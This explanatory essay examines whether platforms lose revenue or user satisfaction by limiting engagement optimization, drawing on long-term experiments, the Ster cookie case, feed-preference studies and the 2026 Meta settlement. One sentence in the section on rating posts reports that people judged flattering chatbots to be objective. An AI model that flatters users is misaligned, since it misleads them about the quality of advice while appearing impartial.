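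The notification test, which Facebook's engineers described in 2022, is the closest of these to declining to optimize. Facebook gave up a reliable way of bringing people back to the app, and it would have recorded a loss if it had ended the test when time spent fell. But it also selected the notifications by relevance, so the later gain may be partly due to better selection. Similarly, Meta (2022) reports that Instagram substantially reduced its notifications with no decline in engagement, using a model that picked the users and messages for which a notification made the most difference, so Instagram improved its objective more than it limited optimization.

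Reversals like Facebook's are rare. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week result would have led to the same decision as the two-month result. Researchers at Microsoft looked for a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. Two months is not very long, though, and the workshop participants named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. They also thought that published work overstates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

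A builder can roughly guess whether a short test will overstate or understate the loss from restraint by looking at what the optimization did for users. If it mostly annoyed them, as extra adverts and notifications do, the benefit of removing it builds up slowly, so a short test overstates the loss. If it was useful, people take a while to notice what they are missing, so a short test understates the loss. This happened with Facebook's partly chronological feed, where the loss was still growing when the test ended.

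### How Google measured a change in habits

Google faced this problem with adverts on its search pages. Showing fewer adverts reduces clicks on the first day, but people who have seen many poor adverts learn to ignore all of them. Suppose a page has ten equally good adverts and Google removes one. Clicks fall by 10% at first. If users come to trust the remaining nine and click on them 12% more often, total clicks end up slightly higher than before.

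Running the test for longer did not solve the problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect of showing different adverts changed with the season and with other updates, and that these changes could hide the slow change in habits. They found two ways to avoid this problem.

At the end of the test, the experimenters showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had got used to. The drawback was that the experimenters had to wait until the test ended, often after several months, to learn anything.

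They therefore drew a new random group of users each day from a large pool that normally saw the old adverts, and showed them the new ones for that day only. These users and the long-term test group saw the same kind of page, so a difference in clicks between them measured how much the long-term group's habits had changed.

The recipe app could use the same method. Suppose people with the ranked list use the app for 10 minutes a day, people who get the newest-first list for one day use it for 9, and people who have had it for six months use it for 8. The newest-first list itself reduces daily use by one minute, and changed habits reduce it by another. If the six-month group used the app for 9.5 minutes instead, half of the initial loss would have faded. The method suits changes people barely notice, such as one fewer advert, but a sudden day of unfamiliar recipes might put people off in a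 way that a permanent change would not.

After each of ten changes to the adverts, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a similar exponential curve. Google then cut the amount of advertising on phones by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues call good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures in their summary, but Google is unlikely to have kept cutting for two years if it had been losing money.

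### Predicting the long run from a short test

Each of Google's long studies took about three months, so the team used them to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Many companies now similarly look for a *surrogate*, an early measurement they can use in place of the later outcome, such as first-week visits in place of visits after six months.

A surrogate is a proxy, and companies can overoptimize it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity on day 60.

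Predictions are especially doubtful for a builder considering restraint, because the company's past experiments mostly tested more optimization, and Sigerson and colleagues found general agreement that surrogates work well only among experiments of the same kind. Prediction is also difficult because, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out, people often stay on the new version after the short test ends, and it keeps affecting them in ways the early data cannot capture.

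Other researchers have recently tried to learn more from short tests. Li (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, combines groups of users who joined a test at different times and fits a curve to how the effect changes. Li also warns that a change can look good early and neutral later but still lose money, because some users left in between. Such methods may help a builder decide which ideas deserve a long test, but Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

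### Users who go elsewhere

If the recipe app becomes less absorbing, some people will look at recipes on Instagram instead. The makers see a user spend ten minutes less in the app, but the user's total screen time is unchanged. The loss to the company is real, but it would be false to claim that the new version gives people back ten minutes of their evening.

The app's own records can suggest that people are going elsewhere, for example if they open it as often as before but leave sooner. To find out where they go, researchers need volunteers who let them record all their browsing or phone use. Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026), in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, registered an experiment of this type in August. It follows people's ordinary browsing for three months. One group sees adverts that are not personalized, and another sees almost no adverts. Teaching trials avoid the need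 for such tracking by giving an exam, which also measures what students learned elsewhere.

People may also switch to another product from the same company. At Pandora, listeners who heard more ads were more likely to buy an ad-free subscription. Someone who looked only at free listening would have counted these new subscribers as losses.

The loss also depends on what competitors do. A test on one app measures the loss while every rival keeps optimizing. If a law required all of them to offer the same plain list, users would have fewer alternatives and each company would probably lose less.

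### Friends in different groups

On a social network, one person's feed affects other people. Suppose that moving Maya to a chronological feed makes her post 4% less, and that moving all her friends to one makes her post another 4% less because they reply to her less often. If the company switches everyone, posting falls by 8%.

A test that assigns individual users at random measures only the first 4%. If half of all users switch, about half of everyone's friends switch too, so both groups post 2% less because of their friends, and the difference between the groups stays at 4%. The results for the long-running chronological feeds in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* have this limitation, because the companies measured effects on the people reading the feeds, not on their friends or the people who write the posts.

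Researchers can detect the problem in the data because, by chance, some people have more friends in the chronological group than others. In this example, people with 70% of their friends in that group would post 1.6% less than people with 30%, whichever feed they have themselves.

A better design assigns whole communities, such as schools or towns, so that most friends get the same feed. This requires a larger sample, because people in one community resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of a community and r is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between communities. With communities of 50 people and r = 0.02, the factor is about 2, so the required sample rises from 40,000 people per group to about 80,000.

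### Traces of earlier optimization

X's ranking had lasting effects through the accounts people followed, so switching it off did not undo the changes it had caused. A test on existing users can therefore miss both the harm optimization has already done and the benefit of never starting it.

The simplest check is to compare new users with long-standing ones. This is possible at Facebook because the company randomly assigns people to a group with or without adverts when they join and never moves them. New people enter both groups all the time, and members of the group without adverts have never seen one in their main feed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split their sample by how long people had been in the experiment and found no significant effect of adverts, however long that was.

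Optimization doesn't always have lasting effects. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment at Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations had no detectable effect on listening once they stopped. People can easily forget a recommendation they played once, whereas an account they follow keeps appearing in their feed.

Long-running holdout groups are also hard to interpret because the company usually keeps improving the version everyone else gets. A gap that widens over three years may mean that users miss the ranking more and more, or that the ranking has become better. Google's daily groups can separate the two explanations. If people who see the plain version for a single day also show a larger loss than one-day groups did three years ago, the ranking has improved.

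### The Dutch broadcaster that dropped tracking

The best-known claim that restraint costs nothing comes from the Dutch public broadcaster NPO. Its online adverts used to depend on cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. In January 2020 NPO's sales house, Ster, switched entirely to contextual advertising, which matches an advert to the programme or article beside it. Ster's system used programme subtitles to place adverts, so a travel company could advertise beside a talk show on the day its guests discussed holidays.

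Online revenue rose by 62% in January and 79% in February compared with the same months of 2019, according to MediaPost's *How To Learn To Stop Worrying And Love The Cookie-Less Future* (2020). Earlier figures in Brave's *New data shows publisher revenue impact of cutting 3rd party trackers* show that it was still 8% to 19% higher from March to May, after the pandemic reached the Netherlands. Brave credits the end of tracking for the increase, but it makes a browser that blocks trackers, so it has an interest in this result.

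That is hard to believe, because most of the tracking had ended earlier. Tom van Bentheim, who managed Ster's online team, writes that NPO began asking visitors for proper consent in April 2018 and only one in ten agreed. In 2019 Ster was therefore already showing the other nine adverts without cookies. If the visitors who had agreed brought in 10% of revenue that year, revenue from them would have had to grow about sevenfold to raise the total by 62%.

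Other explanations fit better. Ster had lost 90% of its online advertising space in 2018, started selling cookie-free space at half price, and was still building up the business in 2019, so it had a lot of room to grow. Brave's *Update (Six Months of Data)* reports that Ster sold 174% more display adverts and 26% more video adverts in the first half of 2020 than a year earlier. Ster also dealt with advertisers more directly and paid fewer intermediaries. Some advertisers may have moved money from television to the web. NL Times' *Broadcast ad revenue down nearly 30 percent due to coronavirus* (2020) reports that Ster's television and radio income fell from €94.5 million to €68.5 million in the same half-year. However, that shift could not explain the growth in January and February, before the pandemic.

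Ster's *A future without advertising cookies* reports that, in tests before the switch, display adverts did about equally well with visitors who had accepted cookies and visitors who had refused them. But the visitors had chosen their own groups, and those who refuse tracking may respond to adverts differently. Ster could have ignored the cookies for a random half of the visitors who accepted them and compared the revenue from the two halves. The government wanted commercial messages off the broadcaster's online channels, and most of them ended in 2021, so Ster can no longer run that test and nobody knows whether the growth would have continued.

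Randomized tests elsewhere found large losses. *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) reports a test that switched cookies off for a random sample of users. News publishers earned 62% less from those users on average. Both researchers worked for Google, whose interest is the opposite of Brave's. More recently, *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi) used another Google experiment to study over 200 million adverts shown by more than 5,000 publishers. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies* puts the loss at about 35% worldwide and 66% in the European Union.

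These tests probably overstate what publishers would lose if cookies disappeared for everyone. Advertisers could spend their money on the users who still had cookies, much as users of a plainer app can move to a rival. The publishers also had no reason to rebuild their sales around contextual advertising for a small random share of visitors, whereas Ster spent two years doing so. A publisher that drops tracking while others keep it, and still sells through automated auctions, can expect to lose a third or more of its advertising revenue. One with popular programmes and its own sales staff may lose less, but the Dutch figures don't show how much less.

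## Finding out whether users prefer the unoptimized version

A publisher that stops tracking users can see the lost revenue in its accounts, but finding out whether users like the change is harder. Someone may say she wants an unranked feed, yet leave the ranked one on and spend an hour a day on it.

Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they want, from *revealed preference*, what their behaviour suggests they want. Behaviour covers several different things, so it helps to separate four kinds of evidence.

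| Evidence | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What people say | A survey asks whether they would rather see posts in time order | They may never have tried it, and answering costs them nothing |
| What they choose | The share of users who switch to a chronological feed | Many people never change a setting |
| How long they stay | Minutes per day on each feed | People can stay longer than they meant to |
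| What they would choose if others did the same | The sum a student would pay for a whole campus to leave an app | The situation doesn't exist yet, so people have to imagine it |

In YouGov's poll, more Americans preferred chronological feeds than algorithmic ones. The platforms have a standard reply to such polls. According to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always falls when they get one. Both claims can be true, and the drop in engagement shows that people are wrong about what they want only if the time they spend on a feed measures how much they value it.

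### How use can rise while users get less out of it

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's wishes as the real ones. The considered self decides whether to open the app. After each post, the impulsive self reacts first. If the post appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered self gets a chance to leave.

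Suppose Maya opens her app at lunch. Each post takes a minute, and a minute spent on something else would be worth 1 point to her. While she is interested, a post is worth 1.5 points on average, so she gains half a point per post. After each post, she has a 10% chance of losing interest. So she wants ten posts on average, which leave her 5 points better off.

Let p be the chance that a post leads Maya to the next one. Once she has had enough, she sees at least one more post with probability p, at least two more with probability p², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted posts. She loses a point for each because it takes a minute and gives her nothing. The numbers are invented.

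| Chance that a post pulls her on | Average session | Net benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 minutes | 5 points |
| 50% | 11 minutes | 4 points |
| 75% | 13 minutes | 2 points |
| 80% | 14 minutes | 1 point |
| 83% | 15 minutes | 0 points |
| 90% | She stops using the app | 0 points |

In the last row, an average session would last 19 minutes and leave her 4 points worse off, so on reflection she decides to stay away altogether. The company sees use climb steadily until one of its keenest users suddenly deletes her account, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

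In general, let v be the average value of a post, W the value of the time it takes, and q the chance that the user still wants more after a post. The average session is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) posts long, and the user's net benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). Raising either q or p lengthens the session, but only raising q helps the user.

For example, the company could find posts that kept Maya interested for 14 minutes on average instead of 10, with no pull. She would then gain 7 points. With the original posts and an 80% pull, she also stays for 14 minutes but gains only 1 point. Even if the company wanted to make her happy, it couldn't tell the two cases apart by session length.

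Posts with a strong pull may also be better for users. Suppose a post's value rises by 0.04 points for every 10 percentage points of pull. Maya's benefit is then highest at a pull of 50%, where she gains 6 points from an 11-minute session. Session length keeps rising until the pull reaches about 90%, where she gains nothing from a session of almost 19 minutes. In this example, some optimization for engagement helps her, but further optimization cancels the gain.

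The model shows what could happen but not how often it does. It also assumes that people can predict how much they will benefit from a visit. If Maya underestimated how long she would stay on the app, she might keep opening it even though the visits left her worse off. And some people are happy to waste an evening, so a builder who dismisses every impulse as a mistake may be wrong about them.

If users spend less time on a chronological feed, they may have cut out time they never wanted to spend there, or they may be leaving early because the posts are worse. Return visits are somewhat better evidence of what they prefer, since opening an app is more often a deliberate decision than staying on it, though notifications can also prompt people to open it on impulse.

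### Asking people about each post

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to ask people about what each feed shows them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes a study that did this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users, who all said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

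A browser extension saved the first ten posts in each participant's ranked Twitter feed, covering the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each post, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

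Users rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the unranked ones, a very small advantage for one of the most heavily engineered parts of the product. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so the extra time brought little extra satisfaction with the posts.

For political posts, the result was reversed, and participants rated the ranked ones 0.18 SD lower. This may be because the ranking favoured angry political posts. Across all posts, the ranked feed made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but it also made them 0.12 SD happier.

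A builder could apply this result by keeping the ranking for holiday photos and showing political posts in time order. The system would need to recognize political posts, and it would make some mistakes.

The researchers also sorted the roughly 20 posts by participants' answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed's selection, mostly because participants had rated posts from the other political side lower. The posts were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards opponents. A feed sorted this way would still optimize, using survey answers as the proxy.

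The study has some weaknesses. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The ranking had also influenced whom they followed, and so what appeared in their chronological feeds. The most important weakness for a builder is that people rated posts one at a time. A friend's wedding announcement that appears in neither set of ten posts gets no rating, even if the user would have very much wanted to see it.

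Users can also misjudge what they are rating. People who rated flattering chatbots highly believed the chatbots were being objective. Most people can judge whether they want to see a post, but their ratings of advice or teaching call for more caution.

### Which behaviour matches what people say they value

Some behaviour seems to match people's stated wishes much better than the rest. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. A language model labelled which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. The researchers then compared these labels with how important each user said the values were, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

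The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts. On the whole, people had followed accounts that shared their values, and the ranking then slightly favored posts that went against those values.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less well, with a correlation of about 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the ranking counts each of these replies as a sign that they want more. X's published weights made this worse by counting a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The rant about cyclists at the top of Maya's feed is an example of the same problem.

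The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 961 reactions from 149 people, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Values are also an imperfect guide to reading habits, because someone who cares about peace may want to read about a war.

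Following an account is a decision about what to see in future, while a reply is a reaction to what is already on the screen. A chronological feed uses a person's follows to select posts, but not their replies.

### What a default hides

If people's reactions are unreliable, a builder could offer both versions and count how many people choose each. X offered both a ranked and a chronological feed, and in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed before the study and 24% the chronological one. By that count, users seem to prefer ranking by about three to one.

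But the ranked feed was the default, so the 76% includes everyone who had never thought about the setting. Perhaps all the participants had tried both feeds, and 24% preferred the chronological one. Or perhaps only 30% had ever considered the setting, and 80% of those had chosen the chronological feed, which would also produce 24%.

Among ranked-feed users whom the researchers moved to the chronological feed, 78.9% went on using X at least as much as before, compared with 80.5% of those who stayed on the ranked feed, a difference that could easily be chance. This hints that most of the 76% did not strongly prefer the ranking, since more of them would probably have cut back if they had. Participants were paid to keep to a tab, not to spend time on X, so they were free to use it less.

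People who had to change feeds, in either direction, were only slightly more likely to drop out of the study than people who didn't (22.7% compared with 20.9%). Many users seem to find either version acceptable.

A company could measure this properly by giving new users a random default. Suppose 24% of those who start on the ranked feed switch to the chronological one, and 30% (an invented figure) of those who start on the chronological feed switch to the ranked one. Then 24% want the chronological feed enough to look for it, 30% want the ranked feed enough to look for it, and the remaining 46% keep whichever they get. The company can't infer that last group's preferences from their settings, so it would need other evidence to choose their default. The calculation works only if both switches are equally easy to find and stay where the user leaves them.

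The same caution applies to opt-out rates in Europe, where the largest platforms must offer a feed not based on profiling. A low rate could mean that people like the profiling, or that few know about the option.

Instagram's chronological option for American teenagers was due to arrive later in December 2026, so figures on its use will take time. Hutchinson reports that parents who supervise a teenager's account can make the chronological feed the default, while the teenager can still open the ranked one. The number of users on the chronological default will therefore reflect parents' wishes as well as their children's. A better measure of teenagers' preferences would be how often those with that default go back to the ranked feed, and whether they are glad afterwards that they did.

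### Instagram's case for the ranked feed

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued against chronological feeds to Australian journalists in September 2026, while their government was consulting on a law that would make platforms offer an opt-out. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that without ranking, companies, brands and publishers swamp the feed, and users miss more of what they want to see and spend less time on the app. He said engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop steeply. *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he also warned of harm to creators who rely on Instagram to reach an audience.

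The first of Constantin's two replies is that Australian legislators regard time on the platform as the harm, so the drop in use that Mosseri warns them about is the result they want. This reply addresses engagement but not satisfaction. If people who get the chronological feed report liking Instagram much less, they are not describing an impulse they would rather resist.

The second reply is that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. That may be partly true, but a chronological feed also rewards frequent posting, so these accounts would still post a lot.

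Satisfaction is the strongest part of Mosseri's case, but its strength depends partly on the survey question and how long people had used the new feed. Many Instagram users follow dozens of brands whose posts the ranking mostly hides. When the ranking stops, all those posts appear at once. Users might be much happier a month later, after unfollowing half the brands, or they might have given up by then.

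When Guess and colleagues moved Instagram users to a chronological feed, time spent fell by an average of only 10% over three months. Mosseri's figure of 50% could also be right, because he was giving an upper limit and engagement includes likes and comments as well as time.

Even if Mosseri is right about satisfaction, his argument counts only against feeds in pure time order, not against every feed without predictions. A limit on posts per account would stop brands from burying friends' posts, and a separate page of recommendations would still help people discover new creators. A company that tests only a feed in pure time order won't learn whether users would like one with these changes.

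### When people stay because others do

Even a fair choice between two settings would show only what a user wants while everyone else's settings stay the same. Maya may keep the ranked feed because her friends talk about what they saw there, yet prefer that everyone switched to the unranked one.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured a gap of this kind for whole platforms. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that the offer would later be set by a random draw, and that only those who had asked for that amount or less would get the deal. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since a student who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on a $50 offer.

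They then asked about a larger plan in which every participating student at the same university would leave the platform together. The table gives averages for each platform's users.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the other participants had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
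| Share who would pay something for that | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user in this group. But the same users would pay $24 to have it removed for everyone, which implies that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. People stay on the apps because they would be worse off by this much if they quit alone.

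*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common main reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist, named by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which people use mostly on their own. Only 5% wanted a world without map apps, and students placed a clearly positive value on the apps' existence, so the method does not make every product look like a trap.

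The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to quit an app may like it less than others. The joint departure would also go ahead only if two thirds of students at the university signed up. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, so many thought the question was hypothetical. However, those who considered it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that disbelief did not produce the result.

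The answers were not fully consistent either. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, but 60% would pay for a month's break. Some people may want a break from TikTok without wanting to lose it.

More importantly, the students were valuing the platforms themselves, not the order of the posts. The same trap could exist for ranked feeds, since people who switch to a chronological feed on their own miss the posts everyone is discussing, and creators keep writing for the ranking. But it is probably weaker, because people who switch keep their friends, messages and account, while a student who leaves Instagram loses all three for the month.

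### A test that could settle it

A platform could settle most of this with one experiment. It would build a well-designed unranked feed that limits posts per account and invites users to prune the list of accounts they follow. Users would try that feed and the ranked one for at least a month each, in random order, then choose one for the following month, with no default. Choosing ahead of time makes them more likely to pick the feed they prefer on reflection.

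The platform would also ask people how much they would need to be paid to accept the other feed, first if only they switched and then if everyone at their school or workplace did too. As in the TikTok study, it would act on some of the answers so that people had a reason to be honest. It should include enough new users to analyse separately, because the ranking has not yet influenced whom they follow.

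Each likely result would point to a different decision.

| Result | What a builder should do |
|---|---|
| Most people choose the ranked feed, for themselves and for everyone | Keep the ranking, unless it harms people other than the user |
| Most choose the plain feed in advance, but spend longer on the ranked one | Make the plain feed the default and stop treating time spent as a sign of preference |
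| Most choose the ranked feed for themselves but the plain one for everyone | Try switching whole groups, since an individual opt-out would attract few people |
| People split fairly evenly | Ask each user at sign-up, and ask again later |

A small company can run a cheaper version. The recipe app could ask new users to pick a ranked or a plain list when they join, show everyone both lists during the first month, and then ask again. If many people switch to the same choice after trying both, the second answer deserves more weight than the first.

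## Keeping the choice in place under business pressure and law

A recipe app that asks new users which list they want also has to save their answer. Social media platforms have often offered a plain feed and later made it less plain or harder to find or keep. Several governments have passed or proposed rules that would make it harder for platforms to do this. Builders can learn most from an August 2026 consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement between Meta and American states, because its terms are specific enough to copy.

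### How restraint erodes

Instagram showed posts newest first until 2016. It then began ordering them by predicted interest, arguing that people were missing about 70% of the posts in their feeds. At first the feed still contained only posts from accounts people followed, but Instagram later mixed in posts from strangers. People who preferred the old feed had no setting to restore it.

Instagram brought back chronological order in March 2022 as an option called "Following". Users had to tap the Instagram logo to reach it and could not make it their default, so the app returned to the ranked feed each time they opened it. Someone who opens Instagram 15 times a day would have to switch almost 5,500 times a year to avoid the ranking. Few people will do that, and a company can then cite the low use as evidence that nobody wants the option.

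X kept its "Following" tab but changed how it orders posts. The tab listed posts by time when Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023. In November 2025, X began using its AI model, Grok, to rank the tab by default and made time order an optional setting. People who had picked the tab for its time order now got a ranked feed unless they noticed the change and switched back. A researcher who repeated the experiment by assigning people to the same two tabs could be comparing two ranked feeds.

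A company can also give users more control over everything except the plain feed. In June 2026, Instagram extended its tools for adjusting the algorithm to the main feed, but users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that most platforms have some kind of opt-out but generally hide it in a side menu. No major platform made the opt-out the default, although people using X or Threads on a computer could choose "Following" as their main feed.

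The plain feed can disappear this way without anyone at the company deciding to abolish it. One team moves the button, sees engagement rise slightly and launches the change. Another team finds that the feed does a little better with some ranking. Each test looks like a small success, but none measures whether users can still get what they chose.

Small losses can stop a company from changing a default. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, state attorneys general suing Meta presented evidence that the company estimated that hiding like counts would reduce advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to make it the default. Meta has long maintained that its study of hidden likes was inconclusive.

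Leaving the setting to users achieves little. PBS reports that very few teenagers used Instagram's "take a break" reminders when the company first introduced them. Meta later turned the reminders on by default for teenagers, who can still swipe them away.

### The Meta judgment as a specification

The states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook in ways that drove compulsive use by children. Meta settled during the trial without admitting wrongdoing. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the final judgment on 26 August, the day the parties announced the deal.

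Several of the terms address the kinds of erosion described above.

| What could go wrong | What the judgment requires | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company ranks the plain feed but keeps its name | A definition of a non-personalized feed, with an exception for safety filtering | Safety filters grow into a new ranking |
| Users never find the option | A prompt every 90 days, with neither answer preselected | Users dismiss the prompt without reading it |
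| The app returns to the ranked feed | Parents can lock the plain feed as the default | Teenagers without a supervising parent may have to keep switching |
| The company delays or drops the option | A four-month deadline and a ten-year term | The audits end after five years |

The safety exception is sensible, given the extra untrustworthy material in the chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues tested. Removing an abusive post leaves the others in time order, but a filter that delays posts according to a predicted risk score reorders them and so becomes a ranking. A builder writing a similar rule can let filters remove posts but not reorder the rest, and can require them to treat all users of the same age alike.

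The prompt shows users the choice, so they don't have to find it in a hidden menu. At one prompt every 90 days, a teenager who joins at 13 could see about 20 before turning 18. Preselecting an answer would strongly affect what users choose, since many people tap whatever closes a pop-up. Repeating the prompt helps people whose wishes change, although it may irritate those who made up their minds the first time.

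The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the plain feed as an option for teenagers, though some press reports wrongly describe it as the new default. Teenagers keep the ranked feed unless they or their parents change it.

Critics of the settlement see this as a serious weakness. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC, an American privacy group, calls the plain feed the settlement's most significant means of reducing compulsive use but objects that teenagers have to opt in. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law, makes a related complaint in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the states relied too much on parents and left the default algorithms unchanged.

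Many people keep whichever feed they start with, so a company might fight much harder over which feed is the default than over whether users can switch.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose an independent auditor to check compliance. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor can examine raw data and internal documents, speak to staff and take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

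This goes well beyond what outsiders can learn about chatbot companies' promises. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents will know that someone has checked the feed, but not what they found.

The audits also stop too early. Meta (2026) says that most of the terms last ten years but that the auditor will review its compliance annually for five. For the remaining five years, the states will have to rely on complaints, outside researchers and their own investigations to notice if the plain feed gets worse.

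A builder can adopt much of this without a lawsuit. The recipe app could publish a one-sentence definition of its plain list, save each user's choice with the account, and run an automatic test before every release to check that the list is still in time order and the app still opens on it. Its managers could also require a named person to approve any change to the list, with written reasons, so that a routine engagement test cannot end the choice by accident. Unlike a court order or a contract, these measures don't bind the company if its managers change their minds.

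### The release in December 2026

American teenagers could switch off Instagram's recommendations by 4 December 2026, according to *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026). Meta was about three weeks ahead of the four-month deadline, counted from the date of the judgment. *Meta propose un fil sans recommandations aux ados américains* (Loupia, 2026) reports that supervising parents can set the default feed on Facebook as well as Instagram. Meta plans to launch further protections from the settlement in 2027, according to Hutchinson.

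The change does not cover the whole country, as Meta lists 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as participants, but not Florida or New Mexico. Adults don't get the new default anywhere, although many have long asked for one, according to Ammon News' *US teens, and only teens, can have a ‘Following’ feed*.

Ammon News also reports that teenagers get "Following" as their default only if a supervising parent has selected it, whereas Meta said in August that teenagers would be able to choose a non-algorithmic feed as their own default. If the December report is right, a 16-year-old without a supervising parent can open the plain feed but can't make the app start there, which is the same problem Instagram's option had in 2022. The auditor could check this by creating an unsupervised test account, choosing the plain feed and reopening the app the next day.

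Teenagers can still open the ranked feed, so the parental lock may work more as a reminder than as a restriction. That is a reasonable compromise for a 17-year-old but perhaps a weak one for a 13-year-old.

### Europe: an option that has to last

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each of their recommendation systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. It has applied to the first such platforms since August 2023. The option could be a chronological feed, but a list of the day's most popular posts, the same for everyone, would also satisfy the article.

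Article 38 lets the company choose the default. Article 27 of the same law requires platforms to let users select their preferred option directly and easily from the place where the feed appears. The law doesn't specify how long the app must keep that selection, which became the central issue in a Dutch case.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram sent people back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court agreed that this undermined users' freedom to choose. It ordered Meta to preserve the choice when Dutch users closed the app or moved to another part of it, and to make the option easier to reach. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta appealed.

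The ruling shows that an option is of little use if it does not last. Meta already had a feed without profiling, but Dutch users had to choose it repeatedly. The maximum penalty was small for a company of Meta's size, so the ruling probably mattered more as an interpretation of the law than as a financial threat.

### California and New York: the parent has to agree to ranking

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, start from the opposite default. They prohibit platforms from giving minors what they call an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The term broadly covers feeds that recommend posts based on data about the user or the user's device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow.

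Under the Meta judgment, teenagers get the personalized feed unless they or a parent opt out, whereas under these laws they get it only if a parent opts in. If most families never change the setting, the two approaches will produce very different results, even though both offer the same two feeds.

In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block SB 976's restriction on feeds as a whole but did block its rule on like counts. Meta then filed its own challenge. Until January 2027, the law covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. After that, companies must make reasonable efforts to find out who is a minor, so a company could no longer avoid the rule by not asking.

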